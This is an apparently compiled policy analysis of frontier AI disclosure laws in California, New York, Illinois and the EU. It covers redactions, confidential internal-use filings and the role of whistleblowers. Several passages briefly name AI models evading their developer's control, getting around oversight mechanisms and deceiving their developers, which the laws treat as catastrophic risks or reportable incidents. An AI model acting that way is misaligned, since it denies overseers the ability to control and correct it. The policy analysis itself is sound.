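# What frontier AI transparency laws leave undisclosed, and whether only employees can supply it

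## What frontier AI disclosure laws require and what they leave out

Frontier AI transparency laws require developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they manage the risk of large-scale harm and to report certain events to a government office. California enacted the first in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed, and the European Union addresses similar issues through its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice. The three state laws rely on disclosure rather than setting a level of danger above which a company must keep a model off the market, so much of their effect depends on what the disclosures leave out.

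Whether the state laws apply depends on how much computation went into a model. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It counts as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training on narrower material. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

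### Why legislators chose disclosure

California tried direct rules first. According to Lawfare, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for models and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it amounted to a blanket restriction and was poorly suited to the pace of technical change. In his veto message, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he called for regulation based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He then convened researchers and policy experts to work out what such regulation might look like.

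*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) starts from an "evidence dilemma", a phrase it borrows from an international scientific review. Rules that a government writes early, on thin evidence, may prove useless or unnecessary, but harm may occur while it waits for strong evidence. The report therefore proposes laws that generate evidence. Developers know more about their models than anyone else does, and they already produce much of the relevant information for their own use, so a duty to share it should add fairly little work. An index of 14 major developers that the report relied on gave them an average score of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks, and 15 percent for openness about the effects of their models in use.

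Bommasani and colleagues draw on the history of the tobacco and oil industries to argue that what AI developers publish should be verified. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled the course of global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly described climate projections as speculative, and cigarette makers cast doubt on health risks that their own research had confirmed. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. They argue that a company with the best data on the dangers of its own product can shape what everyone else believes, and that a duty to publish does not prevent this when nobody can check the publication. They therefore propose a "trust but verify" approach, with outside evaluation of models, legal protection for the researchers who do it, and protection for whistleblowers.

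Analysts disagree about how much verification remains in California's law, SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes a scheme in which companies design their own risk management and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statute's wording favours the second view. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) can receive and review filings, and the Attorney General can sue, but SB 53 creates no power to inspect a developer, test a model or order an audit. *Trust but Verify* also says that California needs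 to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

Supporters of the lighter approach argue that detailed rules would soon be outdated. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), a developer's own proposal, warned against rigid government standards because methods for evaluating models go out of date within months. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise judges mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that moves faster than prescriptive rules can. Industry lobbying may also explain the lighter approach. Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the California bill, which lost provisions on safety and liability. Rapid technical change is a decent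 argument against writing test procedures into a statute, but it has little bearing on whether a state should be able to check that a company kept its promises.

### What each regime makes developers produce

AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, sets out four kinds of document. The most important is the frontier AI framework, which a large developer must publish, review every year and follow. It must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what precautions it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. SB 53 does not set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it makes a breach of the company's own framework punishable. Each developer therefore in effect writes the standard a court would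 hold it to, and that standard is harder to breach if it is vague.

Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The remaining documents go to the state: a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of models, and a report of any critical safety incident within 15 days of its discovery. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

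New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's duties nearly word for word, but it shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and requires large developers to register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the act has no whistleblower protections and that the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level. The wish to match California, rather than any technical change, can explain a cut of that size.

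Illinois's SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor once a year to check compliance with the law's framework and reporting requirements. Neither California nor New York has such a rule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. The first audits are not due until 2028, so there is no evidence yet of what they will uncover.

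The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties, and companies can show that they meet them by following the voluntary EU Code of Practice. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice*. The safety and security chapter applies only to the small number of providers whose models pose what the act calls systemic risk. Most of these providers have signed the code, according to the Commission. They must notify the Commission as soon as they know that they are developing such a model. They also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and to national authorities, as Baker Botts' *EU Releases General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and order companies to correct or reduce a risk,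 according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). SB 53 does not give these powers to any Californian agency.

The dates and penalties below for Illinois come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| Regime | In force | Who receives the filings | Maximum penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | Cal OES | $1 million per violation | AGORA |
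| RAISE Act (New York) | January 1, 2027 | Office within the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Morrison Foerster |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Morrison Foerster |
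| AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Wilson Sonsini |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53 is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and that percentage falls as revenue grows. The maximum European fine is always at least 3 percent of annual revenue.

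### The definition of catastrophic risk

Nearly everything that the state laws require hangs on one definition, which New York and Illinois copied from California. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or deploying of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: a toll of over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses exceeding $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

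- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, or in the same unsupervised way does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense) if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

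The definition excludes risks that meet these conditions but arise from information the public could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of shares does not count as a loss of property. The employee-protection chapter of SB 53 uses the same definition but replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model", which makes it slightly wider.

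Under the single-incident condition, ten thousand small frauds by the same model could cost more than $1 billion in total and still, on a natural reading, fall outside the definition. The state laws don't require a developer that has studied such a risk to include it in a framework, a transparency report or a confidential summary.

### Who sees what

Bommasani and colleagues treat what companies should disclose and to whom as separate questions. They lean towards publication because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice that a technology does harm, but they accept that sensitive commercial information may have to go to the government alone. Under the resulting laws, the public can read frameworks and transparency reports. Regulators can also read incident reports and the summaries on internal use. People inside the company can, depending on their job,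 see the underlying test results, the unedited drafts and the discussions behind decisions. Europe's AI Act relies less on publication and directs many of its risk disclosures to public authorities and to firms that build on the models.

Between what insiders know and what the public can read there are five omissions:

1. Developers may cut passages from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.
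2. Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use go to regulators, and the state laws exempt them from public-records requests.
3. A model that a company uses only for its own work triggers no transparency report, because that duty begins when the company makes the model available to outsiders.
4. The state laws require summaries of risk assessments and their results, so full evaluation results can stay unpublished.
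5. No regime requires a direct public account of safety culture, meaning how an organisation treats safety in practice, including whether staff can raise concerns and whether concerns change decisions.

Some of these omissions are easier to detect than others. A developer that redacts a passage must normally describe what kind of material it removed and why, so readers know that something is missing. They get no such notice when a company runs an evaluation and never mentions it. A company's safety culture may not be documented at all, although the Illinois audits will examine something close to it when they assess internal controls.

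### Are employees the only source?

Employees are the only audience that can see all five. If only they can supply the missing information, the rest of these laws depends on whistleblower protection. Anthropic leaned this way in its proposal, which would have made lying about compliance illegal partly so that existing whistleblower protections would apply. But critics at Americans for Responsible Innovation list the press and the Attorney General alongside whistleblowers as sources of enforcement, which suggests that employees are not the only source.

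In the claim that only employees can supply undisclosed information, "employees" has to mean people who disclose without the company's approval. Otherwise the claim is true by definition, since staff handle everything a company publishes. These employees are the only source of a piece of information when no regulator, auditor, victim or outside researcher could have supplied it. Whether they are the only source may also depend on who needs the information, since Cal OES may already have a document that the public has never seen.

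Whether only an employee can supply omitted information depends on who else holds it, whether anyone can compel or allow them to release it, and whether the people with that power would know to ask. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can require technical documentation and model reports, with fines for incomplete or misleading answers. This power is strong when the office suspects that a document exists, but weak when no official has heard of an internal test. In that case, an employee who reveals only that the test took place may supply the information nobody else could.

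Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of this test. Statutes and legal studies of them establish who may see which information, but not what companies actually withhold. Audits of published documents can show that information is missing without revealing what it is. Incidents that became public show how such news got out, but the sample excludes those that stayed secret. Reviews by outsiders with special access indicate how much a non-employee can learn, usually on terms set by the company. An employee's disclosure proves that an employee could supply the information, but not that it would have stayed secret otherwise. Other industries have decades of cases to count, but their laws are different and their products are often easier to inspect from outside.

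## Redactions, trade secrets and filings that only regulators see

The laws expressly permit redactions and confidential filings, two of the five omissions. The text of the statutes mostly determines who else holds this information. Earlier drafts in both California and New York would have let more people read it, but legislators removed those provisions.

### The redaction clause

SB 53 lets a frontier developer redact what it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law (California Business and Professions Code, section 22757.12(f), reproduced in full by AGORA). The developer must describe the character of the redaction and justify it in the published version, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

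Only the word "necessary" limits how much a developer can remove on these grounds. Under a strict reading, a developer that can protect a secret by deleting one figure must publish the rest of the paragraph. But SB 53 does not define the word, and no official has to approve a redaction before publication. The developer is therefore the first to interpret the word, and it benefits from a loose reading.

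A developer must explain a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so the explanation can be vague if describing a weakness would itself help an attacker. A note reading "details of internal monitoring, removed for cybersecurity reasons" would probably be enough, though readers could not tell from it whether the company had needed to remove the material.

Keeping the unredacted text is useful only if somebody can demand it, and SB 53 gives no official a right to see it on request. The Attorney General could obtain it indirectly, through the office's general power under California law to issue investigative subpoenas. A developer that redacts without good cause has arguably failed to publish a compliant document, which is a violation. But a vague note about a redaction seldom gives the Attorney General a reason to open an investigation.

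The clause also does not specify when the five years start. If they run from publication, a company could lawfully destroy the unredacted text while the model was still in use. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, preserved in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), avoided this problem by requiring developers to keep the unredacted document for as long as the model was deployed and for five years after that.

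The clause covers documents that a developer publishes. It does not mention filings with Cal OES, so on a literal reading a company has no statutory right to redact those. But a confidential filing on internal use is only a summary, so a company can leave a fact out without redacting anything.

### Is a failure rate a trade secret?

SB 53 does not define "trade secret" either. A court would probably turn to the general definition in the California Uniform Trade Secrets Act, at section 3426.1 of the Civil Code. Information qualifies if it meets both of these conditions:

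1. It has independent economic value, actual or potential, because the public, or others who could profit from disclosing or using it, do not generally know it.
2. Its owner makes reasonable efforts, in the circumstances, to keep it secret.

A hypothetical developer's draft framework says: "Our monitoring system reviews the model's actions on company servers and, in tests, missed 18 percent of the harmful ones." The company wants to redact the 18 percent figure, citing trade secrecy.

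Any competent company can meet the secrecy condition by restricting the figure to staff who need it and having them sign confidentiality agreements.

Economic value is harder to show. A rival that learned the figure would know how well the system worked but not how to build one. The company could answer that failure rates are valuable as negative knowledge because they spare a competitor from trying a method that does not work, and trade secret law can protect such results. That argument is decent if the figure appears beside a description of the method, but poor if the figure appears alone. The company could also argue that customers might leave if they knew. That loss would be real, but it would happen because the news was unwelcome, not because anyone could exploit it. A court may well refuse to count it, since otherwise almost any bad safety result would be a trade secret.

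Even if the figure qualifies as a trade secret, the redaction still has to be necessary. If the figure's value lies in the combination of method and result, the company could remove the details of the method and publish the result. Cybersecurity and public safety are stronger grounds for redaction, particularly for a breakdown of what the system misses. Someone planning to misuse the model through a stolen staff account gains little from knowing that 18 percent of harmful actions get through, but much more from knowing that most of those are small changes to code. On this analysis, the company may remove the breakdown but should publish the overall rate. Another lawyer could reasonably disagree, and at the time of publication the decision rests on the opinion of the company's own lawyer.

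New York's original act had its own definition of "trade secret", which was close to California's but also required that others could not readily discover the information by proper means. The amended act doesn't define the term, which leaves its meaning to New York's courts.

A developer may never face the question, because SB 53 doesn't require it to write such a sentence. The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" its assessments and precautions, and the transparency report only has to summarize results. An earlier version of the bill required the document that later became the framework to describe the company's procedures "in specific detail", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing. California dropped that phrase, while New York's amended act still requires a description "in detail".

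Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, argued that making developers justify redactions was less effective than not requiring them to disclose confidential information. Their letter appears in a second analysis with the same title, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) of September 11. The enacted law keeps the duty to justify redactions, but it requires so little detail that a careful drafter may seldom need to redact anything.

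### Who checks a redaction

Three earlier texts gave someone outside the company access to what it had redacted. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have given the public and the Attorney General redacted records and let the Attorney General request unredacted copies, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September 2025.

New York's legislature passed a similar rule in 2025 in the original RAISE Act. As AGORA records it, the Act required a developer to publish its safety protocol with "appropriate redactions" and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. If those offices asked, the developer had to show them the protocol with redactions only where federal law required them. Developers could therefore withhold trade secrets from the public but not from the state.

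SB 53 briefly included a different solution, independent audits. Amendments that the bill's author accepted in July 2025 would have required one every year from 2030. Auditors would have had access to everything the company produced to comply with the law, and anything else they reasonably needed, and would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared going without independent audits to letting students grade their own exams. By September the bill no longer required audits, a change that the committee attributed, along with others, to opponents' concerns.

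As enacted, California's SB 53 gives no outsider a right to check a redaction, and neither does New York's final RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original New York act on condition that the legislature amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the whole article. The bill's redaction clause matches California's, and the bill removed state officials' right to see the redacted material on request.

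The New York office can still make rules requiring further reporting or publication, and the act gives sending frameworks to the office as one example. It is unclear whether such a rule could require the unredacted version. Developers could fairly argue that it could not, because the legislature had just repealed a clause with exactly that effect.

New York's amendment also narrowed the ban on deception. The original act prohibited knowingly false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in or about the required documents. The final act, like SB 53, covers only statements. A company that advertised a monitoring system's successes in its framework and left out the failures might still break the law, because a half-truth can mislead. But the attorney general would have to tie the omission to a statement the company had made.

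A company can also invite outsiders to read what it has redacted, as Anthropic has done with its risk reports, but under the state laws the company chooses those readers.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

Confidential filings matter most for models that the public cannot examine. Frontier developers often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards (Narayan 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). SB 53 specifies almost nothing about what the summaries Cal OES receives on these models must contain.

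A developer can replace the normal quarterly filing with "another reasonable schedule" by telling Cal OES in writing, and the office does not have to agree. A company could choose to file once a year, and an official who objected would have to argue that a year was unreasonable. The duty also covers only assessments the company carries out, so a company that does few has little to summarize. How many it does depends largely on a framework it wrote itself.

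Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page for its reporting portal, offers confidential submission of critical safety incident reports and the periodic summaries on internal use. The office must limit access to the summaries to personnel "with a specific need to know". The summaries are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request state records. Such an exemption normally lets an agency refuse a request but doesn't forbid it to release the record voluntarily. The need-to-know rule appears to remove that discretion for the summaries.

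Two gaps in the statute affect officials rather than the public. Cal OES "shall review" the incident reports that developers file, but no provision requires anyone to review the internal-use summaries. The clause that lets Cal OES and the Attorney General pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies mentions only incident reports and employee reports, so it is doubtful that the Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, will routinely see the summaries.

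The annual reports will not fill either gap. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce a report each year for the legislature and governor with anonymized and aggregated information about critical safety incidents. The report does not have to cover the internal-use summaries, even in aggregate, and it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. With so few large frontier developers, anonymity will be hard to preserve unless the information is very general.

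There may also be few incidents to count. The July 2025 version of the bill treated any unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behavior, as a critical safety incident. The committee's amendments would also have counted the first time a model crossed one of its developer's own danger thresholds. Under the enacted definition, unauthorized access to weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and crossing a threshold does not count. Of the four kinds of incident that remain in the definition, only a model's deception of its developer can count before anyone is harmed.

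Under SB 53, California could stop receiving some incident reports. If Cal OES designates a federal reporting standard at least as strict as California's, a developer that follows it complies with California's incident-reporting section without necessarily reporting to the state. New York has a similar provision but requires developers to send the state copies of their federal reports. Davis Polk noted in 2026 that no such federal standard yet existed.

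### How the summaries became confidential

The July 2025 version of the bill would have required a large developer to post on its website "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of its models, on a schedule, set in days, in its safety protocol. The developer could make redactions on the usual grounds. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release, and that publication would help decision-makers, experts and the public prepare.

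The September analysis lists amendments that removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and had developers send confidential summaries to Cal OES instead. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still justified the provision on the grounds that risk emerges early, but its explanation no longer mentioned the public.

Under the July text, anyone could have read the assessment itself on the company's website, apart from redactions. After the amendment, Cal OES, the state's emergency office, receives a summary instead. The office may therefore learn less about internal models under the enacted law than the public would have learned under the July text.

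An Assembly floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), cites an estimate that Cal OES's continuing costs could be in the low millions of dollars a year, depending mainly on how many people it needed to receive the summaries, review incidents and write the annual reports.

### New York and the European Union

New York's filings go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. This office is in a stronger position than its California counterpart for several reasons.

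| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule other than quarterly | Developer specifies it in writing | Developer requests it and the office must agree |
| Access to internal-use reports | Personnel with a specific need to know | Personnel authorized to know |
| Reports it may share within government | Incident reports and employee reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries |
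| Annual report | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
| Contents of annual report | Anonymized, aggregated information on incidents | The same, plus any information the office considers relevant to frontier model safety |
| Source | AGORA | New York State Senate |

The sharing rule may matter most in practice because it makes the attorney general, who can sue, more likely to read what companies say about their internal models. It requires the New York office to consider sending the attorney general incident reports and summaries. The annual report could also describe patterns in the summaries, within limits on trade secrets and security like those in California. Neither power guarantees that anyone will study the filings closely. Davis Polk expects the office to review risk assessments, but the act, like California's, requires it to review only the incident reports that developers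 submit.

The act's exemption from public-records requests appears to cite the wrong section. It covers internal-use reports that developers make under section 1421, but section 1422 is the one that requires those reports. California's exemption cites the correct section, so New York probably introduced the error when it adapted the text. A court would likely apply the exemption as the legislature intended, particularly since the act separately provides for confidential submission.

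New York's office is only starting work. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026), and opened its registration portal on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so the public will know which companies have registered but not what they report.

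Narayan argues that states could securely share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, and that New York could start without new legislation. This would help states that receive no such reports under their own laws, but it would not make the reports public.

The European Union's regulator receives more information than either state's. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice agree to give the AI Office a model report by the time they place a model on the market. The report describes how the company assessed and reduced systemic risks. The company may redact it only where national security law requires, so it cannot withhold trade secrets from the AI Office.

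The European public has a weaker claim. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would undermine security. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. However, the EU's general rules on access to documents let anyone request a document the Commission holds, and an overriding public interest can outweigh commercial confidentiality. Such a request may well fail, but the requester can argue that disclosure is in the public interest, which SB 53's flat exemption does not allow.

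*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks, and elements of that consensus are inspiring a possible federal bill. There is no such consensus on who may read the unredacted versions. If Congress copied the state laws on this point, it would adopt the model that gives regulators less access.

### Should this information be secret?

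Security is the most persuasive reason for keeping some of this information from the public. A description of how to defeat a safeguard helps attackers immediately, while the company may need weeks to fix the problem. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 in September 2025 extended this argument to Cal OES, warning that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries and that the law could "unintentionally make us less safe". They quoted advice from Bommasani and colleagues that specific vulnerabilities need careful disclosure, with advance notice to those who can fix them. According to the same passage, however, developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security. The advice therefore supports redacting instructions for an attack, but gives little support to hiding the overall result of an assessment, and less to withholding that result from the state.

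A second argument for confidential filings is that companies might be more candid in them. A company that expects headlines about every weakness it admits will have its lawyers edit each sentence of a public report. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot test it for frontier AI because they cannot see the confidential summaries to compare them with the published documents. Candor also helps only if officials read the filings and act on them.

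Competition justifies less secrecy than companies might like. Companies have a reasonable case for redacting methods, which rivals could copy. The case for redacting results is weaker if every large developer has to disclose them, because a shared duty removes much of the penalty for being the only company to admit a failure. Anthropic warned in its letter supporting SB 53 that, without a law, companies could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs in order to compete. Chemical and fracking companies have also long relied on trade secrecy to resist disclosure.

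The strongest argument against secrecy is that a company can misjudge its own results in good faith, and someone is more likely to notice the error if more people read them. The committee argued in July 2025 that if companies publish the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous, outside experts can test models against the same thresholds and verify the companies' reports. It also worried that if only the Attorney General saw incident reports, other decision-makers who could respond to a risk might overlook it. An emergency-management agency and a financial regulator seem unlikely to have many specialists in AI evaluation, which makes it riskier to rely on them as the only outside readers.

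These arguments justify keeping some details from the public, but they are much weaker reasons to keep them from a regulator, which does not compete with AI companies and can store sensitive documents securely. The original RAISE Act made that distinction, and the EU Code of Practice still does. California's redaction clause treats the public and the regulator alike, although the usual reasons for secrecy don't require it.

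### Is an employee the only source?

The public has almost no source other than employees for redacted information about a company's internal systems. In the invented example, no California official automatically receives the 18 percent figure, and no outside researcher can measure a monitoring system that runs only on company servers. A contractor who helped with the tests might know the figure but would probably be under a confidentiality agreement, and the September 2025 amendments removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections. Otherwise, the figure would become public only through legal action or if the company released it.

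Redactions hide less about models that have been released. If a company redacts the failure rate of a public chatbot's safeguards, researchers can estimate it by attacking the safeguards. They may not reproduce the company's number, but they can tell whether the safeguards work.

Officials also learn something from internal-use summaries, but the law gives them no evident way to tell the public. An employee who wants the public to know faces a similar obstacle. SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but it also exempts those reports from public records requests, so the public may not learn what they contain.

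The public needs employees less for incident reports than for any other filing. Most qualifying events involve death, injury or large property losses, so victims, police and journalists will usually know that something happened, even if they do not know that an AI model contributed. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer, which can meet the definition without leaving any trace outside the company.

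Whether regulators need an employee to supply redacted text depends on the regime. The AI Office does not need one for companies that have signed the code, because it is entitled to their unredacted model reports. California's Attorney General can seek redacted text by subpoena, and can tell where to look from the note that marks a redaction. But an employee may be the only person who can reveal that the stated justification for a redaction is false, which would make a subpoena worth issuing.

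Summaries create a harder problem because nothing in them marks an omission. If a company carried out five assessments of an internal model and summarized four, Cal OES would receive a document that looked complete. The Attorney General could demand the fifth only after learning that it existed. From 2028, the auditors that Illinois requires might find it while checking whether the company had met its reporting duties under that state's law. Until then, if the company kept the assessment entirely in-house, the Attorney General would almost certainly have to learn of it from an employee.

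## Legal studies of models used only inside the company

A company can use a frontier model for months without publishing a transparency report on it, because that duty begins only when the company deploys the model. SB 53 defines "deploy" as letting a third party use, copy or modify a frontier model, or combine it with other software. A company's own staff are not third parties, so their use doesn't count, whatever its scale or purpose. The definition also excludes giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a company can send an unreleased model to outside testers without publishing a report. New York's RAISE Act also defines "deploy" in terms of third parties.

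This trigger suits a product that can do little harm until customers have it, but an AI model can do harm earlier. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that internal models often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and the company's own code. Staff may also use versions without the usual safety filters. Internal models tend to be a company's most capable. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

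### What SB 53 requires for internal use

Several other duties do apply to internal use. According to AGORA's record of the statute, a large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover the risk that a model used internally gets around its oversight mechanisms. Cal OES receives confidential summaries of the company's assessments of risk from internal use. The form for reporting a critical safety incident includes a question about whether it was associated with internal use.

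The public sees only the framework, which describes procedures rather than particular models. Anthropic's framework, published in December 2025, covers sabotage by AI models and loss of control over them. Readers can learn from such a framework how a company would assess a dangerous new model, but the company doesn't have to disclose in it whether it has one.

The revenue threshold leaves another gap. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model, even if it never releases one. But only large frontier developers, those with revenue above the threshold, have to write a framework or send summaries. A well-funded laboratory that released no models and sold nothing might only have to report critical safety incidents to California.

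### Three gaps in the rules

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines whether the duties in four regimes, as of January 2026, would apply to a system that only the developer's own organization can use. The four are SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU's AI Act together with its Code of Practice, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025. Analyzing the legal texts shows what a company could lawfully leave undisclosed, but not how often companies do so. Kwon and Casper found three gaps that can let internal models escape oversight, each of which appears in some form in all four regimes.

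One gap is that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "extensively", which could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it or how far the company relies on its output. The RAISE Act also covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The federal bill enforces its rules by prohibiting deployment without compliance, but it defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so the prohibition wouldn't affect a company that never released its model.

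SB 53 uses the word "extensively" only in the clause on reviewing assessments before a decision. Kwon and Casper overstate its importance when they describe it as the threshold that triggers obligations. The duties to describe how the company manages internal risk and to send summaries to Cal OES have no such threshold, so a company can't avoid them by arguing that only a few employees use a model.

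The rules also leave a gap because they mostly require checks at fixed points, while internal models can change continuously. Customers want stable versions, but a company can retrain an internal model every day and connect it to new tools. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and modifies throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, but if the company judged each change minor, it need not report anything before the next quarterly summary.

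SB 53 leaves that judgment to the company. The developer must explain in its framework how it decides when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". But this clause concerns the transparency report, so it doesn't help with a model that never leaves the company. Europe's Code of Practice ties updates to events, such as giving a model additional tools, but the provider has to reassess a model only when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier safety justification has been "materially undermined".

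The remaining gap is that officials can't find out independently which internal models exist, what they can do or how staff use them. Internal models normally produce none of the evidence outside the company's control that released models do, such as user complaints, researchers' tests and press coverage. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials need facts about a model to establish that a law applies, but can't compel the company to supply those facts until they have established it. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy obtain code, training data and model weights "on request", which is much more than Cal OES can demand, but officials would still have to know which companies to ask. New York's register of large developers identifies those companies but doesn't list their internal models.

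The information gap is probably the most serious because better drafting elsewhere in the law would not close it. Even if a legislature defined "extensively" and required a report after every significant change, officials would still depend on the company to tell them that a change had happened.

Kwon and Casper discuss several remedies without endorsing any. Duties could depend on what a system does, such as working with sensitive infrastructure, so that a company couldn't escape them by calling the work research. Officials would then have to rely on the company's description of what the system does. A threshold based on the total computation used to run a model would be easier to verify, but it might not correspond closely to risk. Other options include auditable logs of every modification, and a ban on public releases until the company's internal use complies.

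### Does Europe's AI Act cover internal models?

Unlike SB 53, the AI Act doesn't expressly say whether it covers internal use. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who test them, examines this in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). The paper calls it an open question but concludes that the act arguably does apply, with one narrow exception. Pistillo sets out the legal argument in detail.

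The argument depends on the act's distinction between an AI model and an AI system, which combines a model with other components such as tools and an interface. The act applies to a system once a provider puts it "into service", which includes supplying it for the provider's own use. It applies to a general-purpose model only once the provider places it on the market, but Recital 97, in the act's explanatory preamble, states that a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An internal model needs tools and permissions to do much useful work, so most of the internal models that matter would count as placed on the market.

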